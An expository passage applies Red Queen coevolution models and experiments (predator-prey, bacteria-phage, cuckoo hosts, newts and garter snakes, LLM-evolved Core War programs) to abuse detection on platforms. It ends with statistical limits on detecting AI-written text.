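All three patterns could occur on a platform. Suppose a platform refuses links from accounts less than a week old. Abusers leave new accounts idle for a week, the platform raises the minimum to a month, and the abusers wait a month. This is escalation, because each side responds to the other by lengthening the wait. If a filter recognises only the most common scam scripts, abusers gain by using rare ones, including old ones that the filter no longer looks for, so the frequency of each script fluctuates. The scammer in the opening example who used 120 disguises in ten years was in a chase,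 at least in the version where later disguises were no harder to learn than earlier ones.

Biologists now use the term "Red Queen" more broadly as a result. According to *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, researchers first interpreted perpetual "running" as unbounded evolution, as in an arms race, and now also apply the name to oscillations. Recent Red Queen research may therefore be evidence of a cycle rather than an endless contest.

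Red Queen dynamics appear most readily in models where selection is about equally strong on both sides. Brockhurst and his co-authors think that most hosts and parasites meet this condition. Many predators and prey do not, although prey that can injure or poison an attacker make the stakes more equal. Competitors tend to diverge, which weakens selection on both.

#### How a slow response can sustain a cycle

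Wortel and colleagues added some of the ecological detail missing from the 1984 model. In their simplest case, an insect species has two types, A and B, which live on different host plants. Each type does better when it is common, for instance because mates are easier to find on the same plant, and this creates a fast positive feedback. Type A's plant can also build up defences, which creates a slow negative feedback. Type B's plant has no such defences.

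When A is common, the plant it attacks builds up defences until A can no longer stay common. B then takes over quickly, helped by the advantage of being common. With few A insects left, the plant loses its defences, and eventually A returns. Wortel and colleagues proved that these cycles continue indefinitely from almost any starting point, provided the plant's response and the mutations between types are slow enough compared with population growth.

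The speed of the response changes the outcome. In their example system, with speeds of 0.0005 for the defences and 0.00005 for mutation, the two types kept replacing each other forever. When both processes were 200 times as fast, the system settled at an equilibrium. Without mutation, one type died out.

Wortel and colleagues mention flu vaccination as a slow negative feedback that people create, because vaccines protect against the strains that were common in an earlier season. A platform creates a similar feedback when it retrains its filter on last month's most common scams. If scams also became more effective as they became more common, perhaps because scammers shared tools and advice, then under the model a faster filter could end the turnover of methods. Even then, a great deal of abuse could remain at equilibrium.

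### What happens when attack and defence are costly

van Velzen and Gaedke (2017), in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution*, modelled a predator and a prey species that evolve while their populations grow and shrink. The prey have a level of defence, u, and the predators a level of offence, v. The rate at which predators attack successfully is

a(u,v) = a0/(1 + e^(θ(u−v)))

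where a0 is the highest possible rate and θ, set at 10, determines how sharply the rate changes with the gap between the traits. If defence and offence are equal, predators achieve half the maximum. If defence is ahead by 0.2, they achieve only 12% of it.

Both traits have a price. Defence lowers the growth rate of the prey, r, and offence lowers g, the efficiency with which predators turn food into offspring:

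r = r0·e^(−cx·u²) and g = g0·e^(−cy·v²)

Here r0 and g0 are the values without any defence or offence, and cx and cy measure how strongly the traits reduce those values. A defence of 0.5 leaves the prey with 78% of their maximum growth rate when cx is 1, but only 8% when cx is 10.

Van Velzen and Gaedke varied the fitness penalties for offence and defence from 0 to 10 and found that their ratio mattered more than their absolute size. When the penalty for offence was much higher than the penalty for defence, the predators always died out, because they could not sustain enough offence to feed themselves. When both penalties were very high, the two species coexisted at a stable equilibrium. Most other combinations produced continuing cycles. A high penalty for defence combined with a low penalty for offence could also lead to an equilibrium, but only where the populations would have been stable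 without evolution.

The cycles took two main forms. When offence carried a slightly smaller fitness penalty than defence, the prey became well defended and multiplied, and predators recovered only after their offence had caught up. In these cycles, predators were most numerous when prey were scarcest. When defence carried a distinctly larger penalty than offence, the prey stayed poorly defended and scarce, predators were abundant, and both traits varied only a little. Methods still cycle in this second pattern, but the attackers are winning in practice.

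When predators adapted quickly, defence and offence stayed higher on average and oscillated less. The population cycles then had the same shape as those of predators and prey that do not evolve. Van Velzen and Gaedke warn that rapid adaptation on both sides may be indistinguishable from no adaptation when judged by population numbers alone. A platform that published only its monthly scam volume could hide a similar amount of adaptation, intentionally or not.

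Other details of the contest can matter as much as cost. In *Coevolution in a One Predator–Two Prey System* (Mougi, 2010), the result for a single predator and prey depended on handling time, the time a predator takes to deal with each catch before it can hunt again. Traits and populations settled at fixed values when handling time was short, oscillated continuously when it was long, and showed both behaviours at intermediate values.

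Mougi then added a second prey species. In the earlier three-species game, a third species usually stops endless one-way change. In Mougi's model, a poorly defended newcomer could also stabilise the system. But if the newcomer was well defended and arrived in large enough numbers, it evolved still better defences while the original prey lost most of theirs, and the previously stable community began to oscillate. A new participant may therefore upset an equilibrium between two opponents.

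### The life-dinner and rare-enemy principles

Dawkins and Krebs also asked which side would be ahead. Under their life-dinner principle, a rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while a fox that fails loses only its dinner. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should stay ahead. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that a fox that fails too often will starve, but pointed out that it may have bred first.

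In 1982 Dawkins proposed the rare-enemy principle, which has the opposite implication. If foxes are rare, most rabbits seldom or never meet one, so being able to outrun a fox makes little difference to how long a rabbit lives, whereas every fox has to catch rabbits. McLean and colleagues combined the two principles in one model to see which had the stronger effect.

#### How strong selection is on each side

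The model uses the following quantities:

- Nx and Ny are the numbers of prey and predators.
- a is the number of attacks that each predator makes per unit of time.
- p is the share of attacks that end in a kill.
- μx and μy are the rates at which prey and predators die from causes that have nothing to do with the contest, such as disease.
- b is the predators' sensitivity to starvation. A higher b means that missed meals kill them sooner.

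Ny predators each attack at rate a, and their attacks are spread at random over Nx prey, so each prey animal faces a·Ny/Nx attacks per unit of time. A share p of attacks kill the prey, so each predator makes kills at rate a·p. McLean and colleagues assume that a predator's death rate from starvation is b/(ap), which doubles if its kill rate halves.

The average lifespan is 1 divided by the total death rate. Lifespan for prey, Wx, and for predators, Wy, is therefore

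Wx = 1/(μx + apNy/Nx) and Wy = 1/(μy + b/(ap))

Lifespan measures fitness because the populations stay the same size. When an animal dies, the offspring of a living animal replaces it, so an animal that lives twice as long has twice as many chances to leave offspring.

The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p in the animal's favour, downward for prey and upward for predators. Differentiating the two expressions and dividing by the current lifespan gives

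Sx = aNy/(μxNx + apNy) for prey, and

Sy = b/(bp + μy·a·p²) for predators.

To find out when Sx is larger than Sy, one multiplies out both fractions. The term abpNy then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

b < (ap)²·(Ny/Nx)·(μy/μx)

Selection is stronger on prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts, only when this inequality holds. Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half of all attacks succeed, and predators and prey have the same death rate from other causes. Then b must be below 0.25 when there is one prey animal per predator, and below 0.025 when there are ten. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a large margin, so the life-dinner principle is easy to override.

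In the two formulas for selection, Sx is the share of prey deaths that predators cause, divided by p, and Sy is the share of predator deaths that starvation causes, also divided by p. Selection is therefore stronger on the side where the contest causes a larger share of deaths.

For example, suppose μx and μy are both 1, b is 0.1, and the other values are as before, with ten rabbits per fox. Foxes then kill each rabbit at a rate of 0.05, which accounts for about 5% of rabbit deaths, while starvation accounts for about 17% of fox deaths. Selection is 3.5 times as strong on foxes as on rabbits. If there is only one rabbit per fox, foxes cause a third of rabbit deaths, and selection is twice as strong on rabbits as on foxes. Losing a single chase is still worse for a rabbit than for a fox, but the number of chases in a lifetime has changed.

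This also explains a special case that McLean and colleagues call counterintuitive at first sight. If rabbits die only from foxes and foxes only from starvation, both shares are 100%, so selection is equally strong on both sides, however well foxes tolerate hunger.

Some evidence from nature supports this. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which traits for finding food typically evolved much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten, the reverse of what the life-dinner principle suggests. They also cite Humphreys and Ruxton, whose "dicey dinner" model explains predators' low success rates by the risk of injury, which may lead them to abandon attacks. Frequent failure by a predator therefore does not prove that its prey have evolved further. Similarly, a low success rate among abusers does not prove that the detector is superior, because abusers may be abandoning attempts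 that would put a valuable account at risk.

#### Speeds that rise while the capture rate stays put

McLean and colleagues then gave the animals an actual trait, running speed. Speeds within each species follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the faster animal wins each chase. If the average predator runs at speed ȳ and the average prey animal at x̄, the share of attacks that succeed is

p = Φ((ȳ − x̄)/√2)

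where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Only the difference between the averages matters. The benefit of running slightly faster is greatest when the species are evenly matched, and it shrinks for both of them as the gap widens:

| Predators' lead in average speed | Share of attacks that succeed | Effect of a small gain in speed, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
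| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |

When one side is far ahead, neither side gains much from more speed. If rabbits are much slower than foxes, a slightly faster rabbit will still lose almost every chase, so how long it lives depends mainly on whether it happens to meet a fox.

In many of the simulations, one species pulled ahead for a time and then the gap stopped growing. The formulas for selection suggest that as predators pull ahead, they starve less and kill more prey, so selection on predators weakens relative to selection on prey until the two species improve at the same pace. Speeds keep rising after that, but p, the share of chases that end in a catch, stays constant. For example, foxes with an average speed of 11 catch rabbits with an average speed of 10 in 76% of chases, and foxes at 101 catch rabbits at 100 just as often.

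The value at which p settled depended mostly on the number of prey per predator. When there were many, the predators stayed ahead, and in extreme cases almost every attack succeeded. When there were few, the prey stayed ahead, but p never came close to zero. Very unsuccessful predators are under strong selection to improve, whereas prey that lose nearly every chase may still be under weak selection if chases are rare. The species with shorter generations was not necessarily ahead.

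Of the models described here, this one comes closest to the popular picture of the Red Queen, because its escalation never ends. On platforms, this would mean that methods escalate without limit while the attackers' success rate settles at a stable level. That level need not favour the defender; it could be 90%, for example.

The model gives speed no drawbacks, an important omission that McLean and colleagues acknowledge. A rabbit with an average speed of 100 eats no more and breeds no later than one with a speed of 10. They also hold both population sizes constant, which excludes the effect Abrams described, in which better-defended prey become more numerous.

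### Applying the conditions to platforms

The models give different results on endless escalation largely because they make different assumptions about the penalties for extreme traits. In van Velzen and Gaedke's equations, extreme traits are ruinous, so no trait can increase forever, whereas the running-speed model has no such penalty and therefore no limit. Applying either result to a platform requires knowing how the resources needed for each new disguise or check compare with those needed for the last. Methods can keep changing indefinitely if new disguises continue to take few resources. But abusers may be driven out, like the predators that could not sustain hunting, if disguises come to take far more resources while checks still take few.

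The stakes of the contest matter relative to everything else that determines whether a side survives. A scammer whose whole income depends on getting messages past one platform's filter is like a fox that can die only of starvation. Fraud may have only a minor effect on the platform's profits compared with advertising or competition, in which case the scammer is under stronger pressure. A propagandist on a government salary may still be paid even if nobody reads the posts. None of these biological models includes planning, but a platform can invest in defence before its losses force it to. Game theory handles that possibility better.

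A user who receives one scam a year has little reason to become good at spotting them, as the rare-enemy principle would predict. But a platform with ten million such users receives ten million scams a year, so it has more reason to respond than any single user and far more examples to learn from.

AI may also make the enemy less rare by letting each abuser attempt more attacks. In the inequality for selection, the attack rate a is squared because extra attacks both harm more prey and leave the predators better fed. With ten prey per predator and the other values unchanged, a tenfold increase in a raises the threshold for b from 0.025 to 2.5, so selection is stronger on the prey over a much wider range of conditions. If the comparison holds, cheap AI-written messages would increase the pressure on defenders more than on abusers. This assumes that the additional messages cost nothing and succeed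 as often as earlier ones.

A platform's options also depend on whether its detector has to exceed an abuser's trait or match it. Raising the minimum account age works against every abuser with younger accounts, but they can respond by waiting longer, and honest newcomers have to wait too. A filter for a particular script does nothing against a different script, but it can stay useful after abusers move on. In fluctuating dynamics, old parasites return because hosts lose resistance they no longer need. A platform, by contrast, can keep an old filter running as long as the computing it requires and its false positives are tolerable, so abusers can't get past it by reviving the old script and have to invent a new one.

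## Experiments and field studies of coevolving opponents

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, are among the few opponents that biologists can watch evolve together. Both multiply fast enough to evolve within days, and researchers can freeze samples along the way and revive them later. The most closely studied pair is the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2, which kills the bacteria it infects by bursting them open.

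With frozen samples, researchers can run a time-shift experiment, which tests one side against opponents from its past, present and future. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, exposed bacteria from day 9 of their cultures to phages from the start, the same day and day 14. They streaked each bacterial sample across a line of phages on a plate of nutrient jelly. If the bacteria failed to grow there, the phages could infect them.

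Escalation and fluctuation leave different patterns in such a test. These invented figures show the share of day-9 bacteria that resist each set of phages:

| Mode of coevolution | Phages from day 0 | Phages from day 9 | Phages from day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| Fluctuation | 30% | 60% | 30% |

In escalation, bacteria gain new resistance and keep the old, so they do best against old phages and worst against phages that have had time to respond. In fluctuation, they lose old defences as they gain new ones. Resistance to present-day phages is 60% in both rows, so testing only opponents from the same day could not distinguish the two modes. A platform that kept an archive could avoid the same problem by testing this year's filter on last year's scams and last year's filter on this year's scams.

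### Bacteria and phages in the laboratory

In the earliest experiments, mostly with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, coevolution between bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) soon stopped. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reports that it lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a full cycle is a new form of resistance followed by a phage that overcomes it. It ended when a resistant bacterium appeared that the phages could not evolve to infect.

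Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this by an imbalance in the mutations available to each side. A phage has to attach to a particular molecule on the bacterium's surface. Many different mutations can alter or remove that molecule, but only a few let the phage attach to the altered version or to a different molecule. If that were true of all bacteria and phages, the defender would usually win early.

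Koskella and Brockhurst suspect that the laboratory strains were partly responsible. The *E. coli* had long been kept in laboratories and had defective surface molecules, and the phages had specialised in infecting it. In later work with *E. coli* and a phage called lambda, a long arms race began once the phage evolved the ability to attach to a different surface molecule. So a contest that seems finished can restart when one side finds a new method.

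In experiments published in 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and the phage Φ2 together in a nutrient-rich broth and regularly transferred part of each culture to fresh broth. Both sides escalated through more than one cycle, as the bacteria evolved to resist a wider range of phages and the phages evolved to infect a wider range of bacteria.

Alex Hall and colleagues followed the same pair for longer in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011). They tested resistance and infectivity, and sequenced the phage gene for the tail fibre, which is involved in infection. For the first 200 to 250 bacterial generations, one new mutation after another swept through each population. The arms race then slowed, and the range of phages the bacteria could resist and the range of bacteria the phages could infect levelled off. Types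 with different specialities continued to rise and fall in frequency.

Hall and colleagues attributed the slowdown to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist. Mutations that protect bacteria from phages often impair the surface molecules they alter, and phages that infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. A lack of suitable mutations probably did not cause the slowdown. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points out that some populations contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage, but these did not take over.

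Suppose a mutation that makes a bacterium resistant to one more type of phage also lowers its growth by 2%. The mutation is worth having if that type would otherwise kill 5% of bacteria in each generation, but not if it would kill only 1%. Resistance therefore spreads when a type of phage is common and declines when it becomes rare.

Hall and colleagues suggested that arms races may generally give way to fluctuation, because broad attack or defence has drawbacks in many other species too. Their evidence comes from a single pair of opponents. Koskella and Brockhurst describe the later oscillations as continuing indefinitely, but the long experiments lasted about 450 generations, so researchers have observed the oscillations for only about 200 generations.

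### The same opponents in soil

A flask of broth is a poor model of where these bacteria live. In 2011 Pedro Gómez and Buckling reported that when they put the same bacterium and phage into soil with other microbes, both evolved quickly, but the bacteria were more resistant to phages of their own time than to past or future ones. In *Evolution outside the lab*, Waters quotes the geneticist Rotem Sorek, who was not involved, as saying that the bacteria "lost resistance to the first phage". Sorek suggested that bacteria in soil could not maintain old defences while also finding food and competing with other species.

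In the 2015 experiment, Gómez and colleagues tested whether movement mattered. They put the bacteria and phages into trays holding 100 grams of compost, then left some trays alone and stirred others once a day. In a third treatment, they mixed soil with water in glass bottles and shook the bottles continuously. Each treatment had six populations with phages and six without, and the experiment lasted 14 days. Bacteria that evolved without phages showed no detectable resistance, so phages must have caused the resistance seen in the other populations.

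In both the undisturbed and the stirred trays, resistance was highest when bacteria and phages came from the same day, as expected under fluctuation. The evidence for fluctuation was weaker in the phages, whose infectivity did not vary significantly over time. In the shaken bottles, resistance and infectivity both rose steadily, as in an arms race. Gómez and colleagues think that shaking brought bacteria into contact with more phages, which made broad resistance more valuable. In their simulations, mixing could turn fluctuation into escalation when infections were fairly unlikely, but when infections were likely, hosts escalated with or without mixing.

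Nutrients had less consistent effects. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found that extra nutrients shifted coevolution from fluctuating selection to an arms race. When Gómez and colleagues added nutrient broth to soil, bacteria became more numerous but selection still fluctuated. The variety of opponents may matter too. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew the same bacterium with one or two types of Φ2 and found that greater phage variety held back the arms race.

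Fluctuation also occurs outside experiments. Phages on horse chestnut leaves infected bacteria from the recent past most easily and did worse against bacteria from four months earlier, according to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*.

The soil results suggest that the same two opponents can escalate in one setting and fluctuate in another. A large platform is exposed to nearly every kind of scam in circulation, much as bacteria in a shaken bottle are exposed to many phages, so broad defences should be more useful there than on a small forum. But the experiment with shaken bottles lasted only two weeks, and the arms race might have slowed later, as it did in broth.

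### Water fleas and parasites from a Belgian pond

Dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* sink into the mud, as do spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects the water flea and stops it from reproducing. Each year's mud covers the last, so the layers preserve both in order. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues used this record to run a time-shift experiment on a natural population.

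Researchers took two cores of mud from a shallow pond near Leuven and cut them into layers two centimetres thick, each covering two to four years. The oldest layer was at most 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from the eggs in each layer and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, the older layer below and the younger layer above. Parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for parasites from the older layer and 57% for those from the younger layer.

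An arms race would have made the future parasites the most infectious. The lower figure instead suggests that parasites kept adapting to the water fleas common at the time and became less able to infect earlier types. Decaestecker and colleagues modeled this process and found that parasites from a few generations in the future were the most infectious. But one layer of mud can contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When they averaged the model's infections over that many generations, parasites from the same layer were the most infectious, as in the experiment.

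The pattern was not uniform. Parasites from the same layer as the host did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The pattern was clear in the core with three parasite samples per layer, but not in the core with only one. An earlier study at another site compared populations one year apart and found no evidence of coevolution.

The parasites' infectivity showed no net change from the oldest layer to the youngest, but more recent parasites did more damage to the water fleas they infected. They produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more severely. The parasite first appears in the oldest layer that the researchers used, so the increase in damage may reflect a newly arrived parasite adapting to its host. Measuring infection rates alone would not have detected this increase. On a platform, the equivalent would be a constant share of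 scams getting through while each successful scam took more money.

The process may last much longer than the pond sediment can show. In 2024 a team led by Dieter Ebert, who also worked on the pond study, reported that hosts and parasites can keep coevolving without interruption for many millions of years. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024) describes a cycle in which the host escapes through genetic variety, the parasite catches up and the process starts again. This is closer to running in place than to escalation, although the headline calls it an arms race.

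### Newts and garter snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve and muscle signals. The most toxic newts contain up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes in the same region eat these newts, and some populations have evolved 10 to 1,000 times the resistance of related snakes. Much of this resistance comes from changes in the muscle protein that the poison attacks, but it also makes the snakes crawl more slowly.

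Researchers measure a snake's resistance by timing it on a four-metre racetrack before and after injecting it with the poison. The measure is the dose that halves the snake's speed. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared this dose with the amount of poison in local newts at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They called a place mismatched if its newts could not appreciably slow its snakes, or if every snake that ate a newt would be left helpless or dead. In either case, slightly more poison or resistance would not change the outcome, so the two species would exert no selection on each other through these traits.

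Toxic newts generally lived alongside resistant snakes, as would be expected if the two had escalated together. But ten of the 28 places were mismatched, and in all ten the snakes' resistance exceeded the newts' toxicity. Hanifin and colleagues proposed that mutations with large effects had made snakes so resistant that they escaped the arms race, at least temporarily.

That explanation fits only four of the ten places, in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada, where moderately or highly toxic newts live with the most resistant snakes known. At the other six, newts had little or no toxin and the snakes were about as resistant as relatives that had never encountered toxic newts, so there is no sign of past escalation. Four of the 28 places therefore show evidence of an arms race that the attacker won. At those four, the newts' poison no longer protects them from garter snakes,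 although it may still deter other predators.

Even where newt toxin and snake resistance match, they may not have risen in response to each other. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, examined 169 snakes and 138 newts from nine places in Washington and Oregon. How closely the newt populations were related predicted their toxicity better than the local environment or snake resistance did. If snakes had driven the evolution of newt toxin, snake resistance should have been the best predictor. Snake resistance, by contrast, differed between populations more than their ancestry would explain, as expected if snakes had adapted to local newts.

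The case that newts changed snakes is thus stronger than the case that snakes changed newts, but an arms race requires each to change the other. A platform's records can be misleading in the same way. If its filters and the scams on it become more sophisticated together, the cause could be that better language models became available to everyone.

### Strength and recognition

Newts and snakes compete on a single scale. Kniskern and Rausher (2001), in *Two modes of host–enemy coevolution*, distinguished such contests of strength from contests of recognition, in which the defender has to identify the enemy and the enemy benefits from going undetected.

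Contests of recognition depend on matching, but they can escalate as well as fluctuate. Plants detect fungi and other pathogens by recognising their molecules, and pathogens evolve ways to avoid or suppress the response. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* describes the result as an escalating series of defences and counter-defences. Recognition can also escalate in the sense that a defender comes to recognise more and more kinds of enemy. It is limited partly by mistakes, as birds that raise cuckoos illustrate.

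### Cuckoos and their hosts

The common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest. The cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs and chicks, so a host that fails to reject the egg loses its whole brood. In the 1980s Nick Davies and Michael Brooke tested British birds by placing model eggs in their nests. Reed warblers rejected many eggs that looked different from their own, and the cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers lay eggs resembling the warblers' eggs. Species unsuitable as hosts, such as those that feed their young on seeds, rejected few model eggs. It seems that hosts became more discriminating because of cuckoos, and that cuckoos evolved more convincing eggs in response.

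Dunnocks, small brown birds common in British gardens, accepted almost any egg. Their own eggs are plain blue, while the cuckoo eggs laid in their nests are speckled. Dunnocks may be recent hosts that have not had time to evolve a defence, although a merlin in a poem Chaucer wrote around 1380 already calls the cuckoo the murderer of the dunnock that raised it. Or cuckoos may lay in so few dunnock nests that rejecting eggs would do more harm than good.

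Rejection can do harm because a bird may throw out its own egg. Suppose that a normal nest has four eggs and that a cuckoo replaces one of them with its own. A host that removes the cuckoo's egg saves three chicks. Suppose also that a host that tries to reject cuckoo eggs finds 70% of them, but throws out one of its own eggs in 10% of the nests that no cuckoo has visited. If q is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection saves 0.7 × 3 × q chicks per nest on average and loses 0.1 × (1 − q). It is worthwhile when

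2.1q > 0.1(1 − q)

or when cuckoos use more than about 4.5% of nests. A mistake in a nest with a cuckoo egg costs nothing extra, because the host would have lost that brood anyway.

Now suppose that cuckoos evolve a closer match, so that hosts find only 40% of cuckoo eggs and make mistakes in 20% of the other nests. Rejection then becomes worthwhile only when

1.2q > 0.2(1 − q)

or when cuckoos use more than about 14% of nests. If they use 10%, the better disguise has turned rejection from a benefit into a loss, and hosts would do better to accept every egg. The contest over eggs can therefore settle at a point where the defender tolerates some losses, even though it is still able to detect some of the attackers. A platform faces a similar choice when its detector wrongly flags legitimate posts.

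In 1996 Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik applied a model of this kind to reed warblers. They concluded that the warblers should usually accept eggs that closely resemble their own, unless the risk of parasitism seemed high. In their experiments, warblers that had seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest were more likely to reject such eggs. Brooke, Davies and David Noble later found that warblers at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England, rejected far fewer foreign eggs after local cuckoos had become scarce. The change took about a decade, which is too short for genetic evolution to explain it, so warblers can evidently relax a defence when they need it less.

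A successful defence can also prevent another from evolving. If hosts reject most cuckoo eggs, few of them ever raise a cuckoo chick, so the ability to recognise one brings little benefit. Biologists call this effect "strategy blocking". Learning to recognise chicks is also risky, as Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993. If a bird learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood was a cuckoo, it could reject its own young in every later year. Some birds have nevertheless evolved to reject cuckoo chicks. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia seldom reject cuckoo eggs, which look much like their own, but they abandon some of the cuckoo chicks that hatch.

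Strategy blocking could also happen on platforms. If a text filter removes most scams, investigators see few successful ones and may have little reason to develop checks on accounts or payments. The platform would then be badly prepared for abusers who learned to pass the filter. But unlike a warbler, a platform can foresee this and build those checks in advance.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

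*Digital Red Queen* studies coevolving opponents in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can copy itself, search for opponents or plant instructions that make them crash. The last one running wins. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and alter warriors, and kept the altered versions that performed best.

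The researchers first evolved warriors against fixed targets. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the language model had 1,000 steps of alteration and selection to find a warrior that could beat it. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on its own. Most had specialised in one opponent and did poorly against others. They still did much better than warriors the model wrote without any evolution, which beat 1.7% on average.

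Kumar and colleagues then ran multi-round contests, starting from 96 human-written warriors. In each round, the language model evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used to evolve them. Later winners beat or tied with more of these than earlier winners did, so repeatedly changing the opponent had produced warriors able to compete with a wider range of opponents.

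Winners from separate contests also became more alike in how well they performed against each of the 317 test opponents. They reached this similar behaviour without their code converging, much as insects and mammals evolved eyes separately. The trend was weak, appearing only when the researchers combined many contests, and their fitted curve implied that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

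The design of the contest made some of this stability likely. Each new warrior in the full version had to beat all its predecessors, which could not change in response, so a trick that worked only against the latest warrior was not enough, and an old trick could not easily return. Rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were 77% less common when warriors trained against up to ten predecessors than when they trained against only the latest. Each additional opponent also made less difference as the list grew, so change would have tended to slow even if better strategies still existed.

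The programs also had no direct penalty for being generalists, because their score depended only on surviving and outlasting opponents. Such a penalty stopped the arms race between the bacteria and phages. Digital Red Queen shows that facing a series of opponents can favour general defences, and that keeping old opponents in training reduces cycling. It cannot show whether two opponents would reach a stable state if both adapted freely and both incurred penalties for improving.

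### Contests that researchers cannot see

None of these studies recorded endless escalation, and no experiment of finite length could. If the *Pseudomonas* experiment had stopped after 200 generations, the researchers would have reported an arms race with no sign of an end. The fluctuations they saw later could likewise give way to something else after several thousand generations. A two-week experiment in soil can show which mode of coevolution is under way, but not how long it will last.

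Field studies cover longer periods but leave out contests that one side won completely. Hanifin and colleagues studied 28 places where newts and garter snakes both live. If newts had become so toxic somewhere that the local snakes died out, that place would not have been included. This may partly explain why they never found newts ahead, although snakes that can eat other prey would not necessarily die out. Similarly, researchers cannot test model eggs on any bird species that cuckoos drove to extinction.

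Hosts can also win, though their victories are hard to recognise afterwards. Chaffinches and several other birds that cuckoos seldom use today readily reject foreign eggs. Davies and Brooke suggested that these species may once have been regular hosts, until their defences improved enough that cuckoos abandoned them. Studying only the birds that cuckoos still use would miss such cases and overestimate how often the contest continues. Platform researchers may make the same mistake if they study only the abusers who are still posting.

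## Detection theory: statistical limits and games between abuser and platform

Mathematicians and computer scientists have also studied the contest without biological analogies. In their models, one side writes text and the other runs a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. Some of this research is about how well any detector could do. The rest is about what each side would do if it weighed what it could lose against what it could gain.

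### How different human and AI text must be

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes origin detection with two imaginary lotteries over all possible texts. One draws each text with the probability that a human would write it, and the other with the probability that an AI would. A detector is given one text and must pick the lottery it came from. The best rule is to pick the lottery more likely to produce that text, but even this makes mistakes when both lotteries can produce the same texts.

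Total variation distance (TV) is 1 minus the overlap between the two lotteries. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of each text's two probabilities. TV is 0 when the lotteries are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. If half of all texts come from each lottery, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so at a TV of 0.1 the best possible detector is wrong 45% of the time.

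This error rate weights missed AI texts and wrongly flagged human texts equally, which a platform may not want. Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

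Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound follows because TV is also the largest difference any rule can achieve between the shares of AI and human texts it flags. A detector with a false positive rate of x can therefore catch at most a share x + TV of AI texts, and the area under that limit is the bound. For a TV of 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only a little better than guessing.

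| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Largest share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to a platform. If AI wrote 1% of a million posts and TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 9,900 human posts and at most 1,100 AI posts.

### Whether AI text is converging on human text

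The bound applies at any TV, but detection becomes hopeless only if TV gets close to 0. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced language models will have a smaller TV from human text. They acknowledge that this is very hard to check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so they tested it in two simplified settings. In the first, neural networks learned an artificial language of three-symbol texts, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with human web text, recording only which of five groups each word belonged to. Larger models again came closer, but the grouping discards most of what a detector would use, so the real distances may be much larger.

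*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the same argument with a second inequality:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

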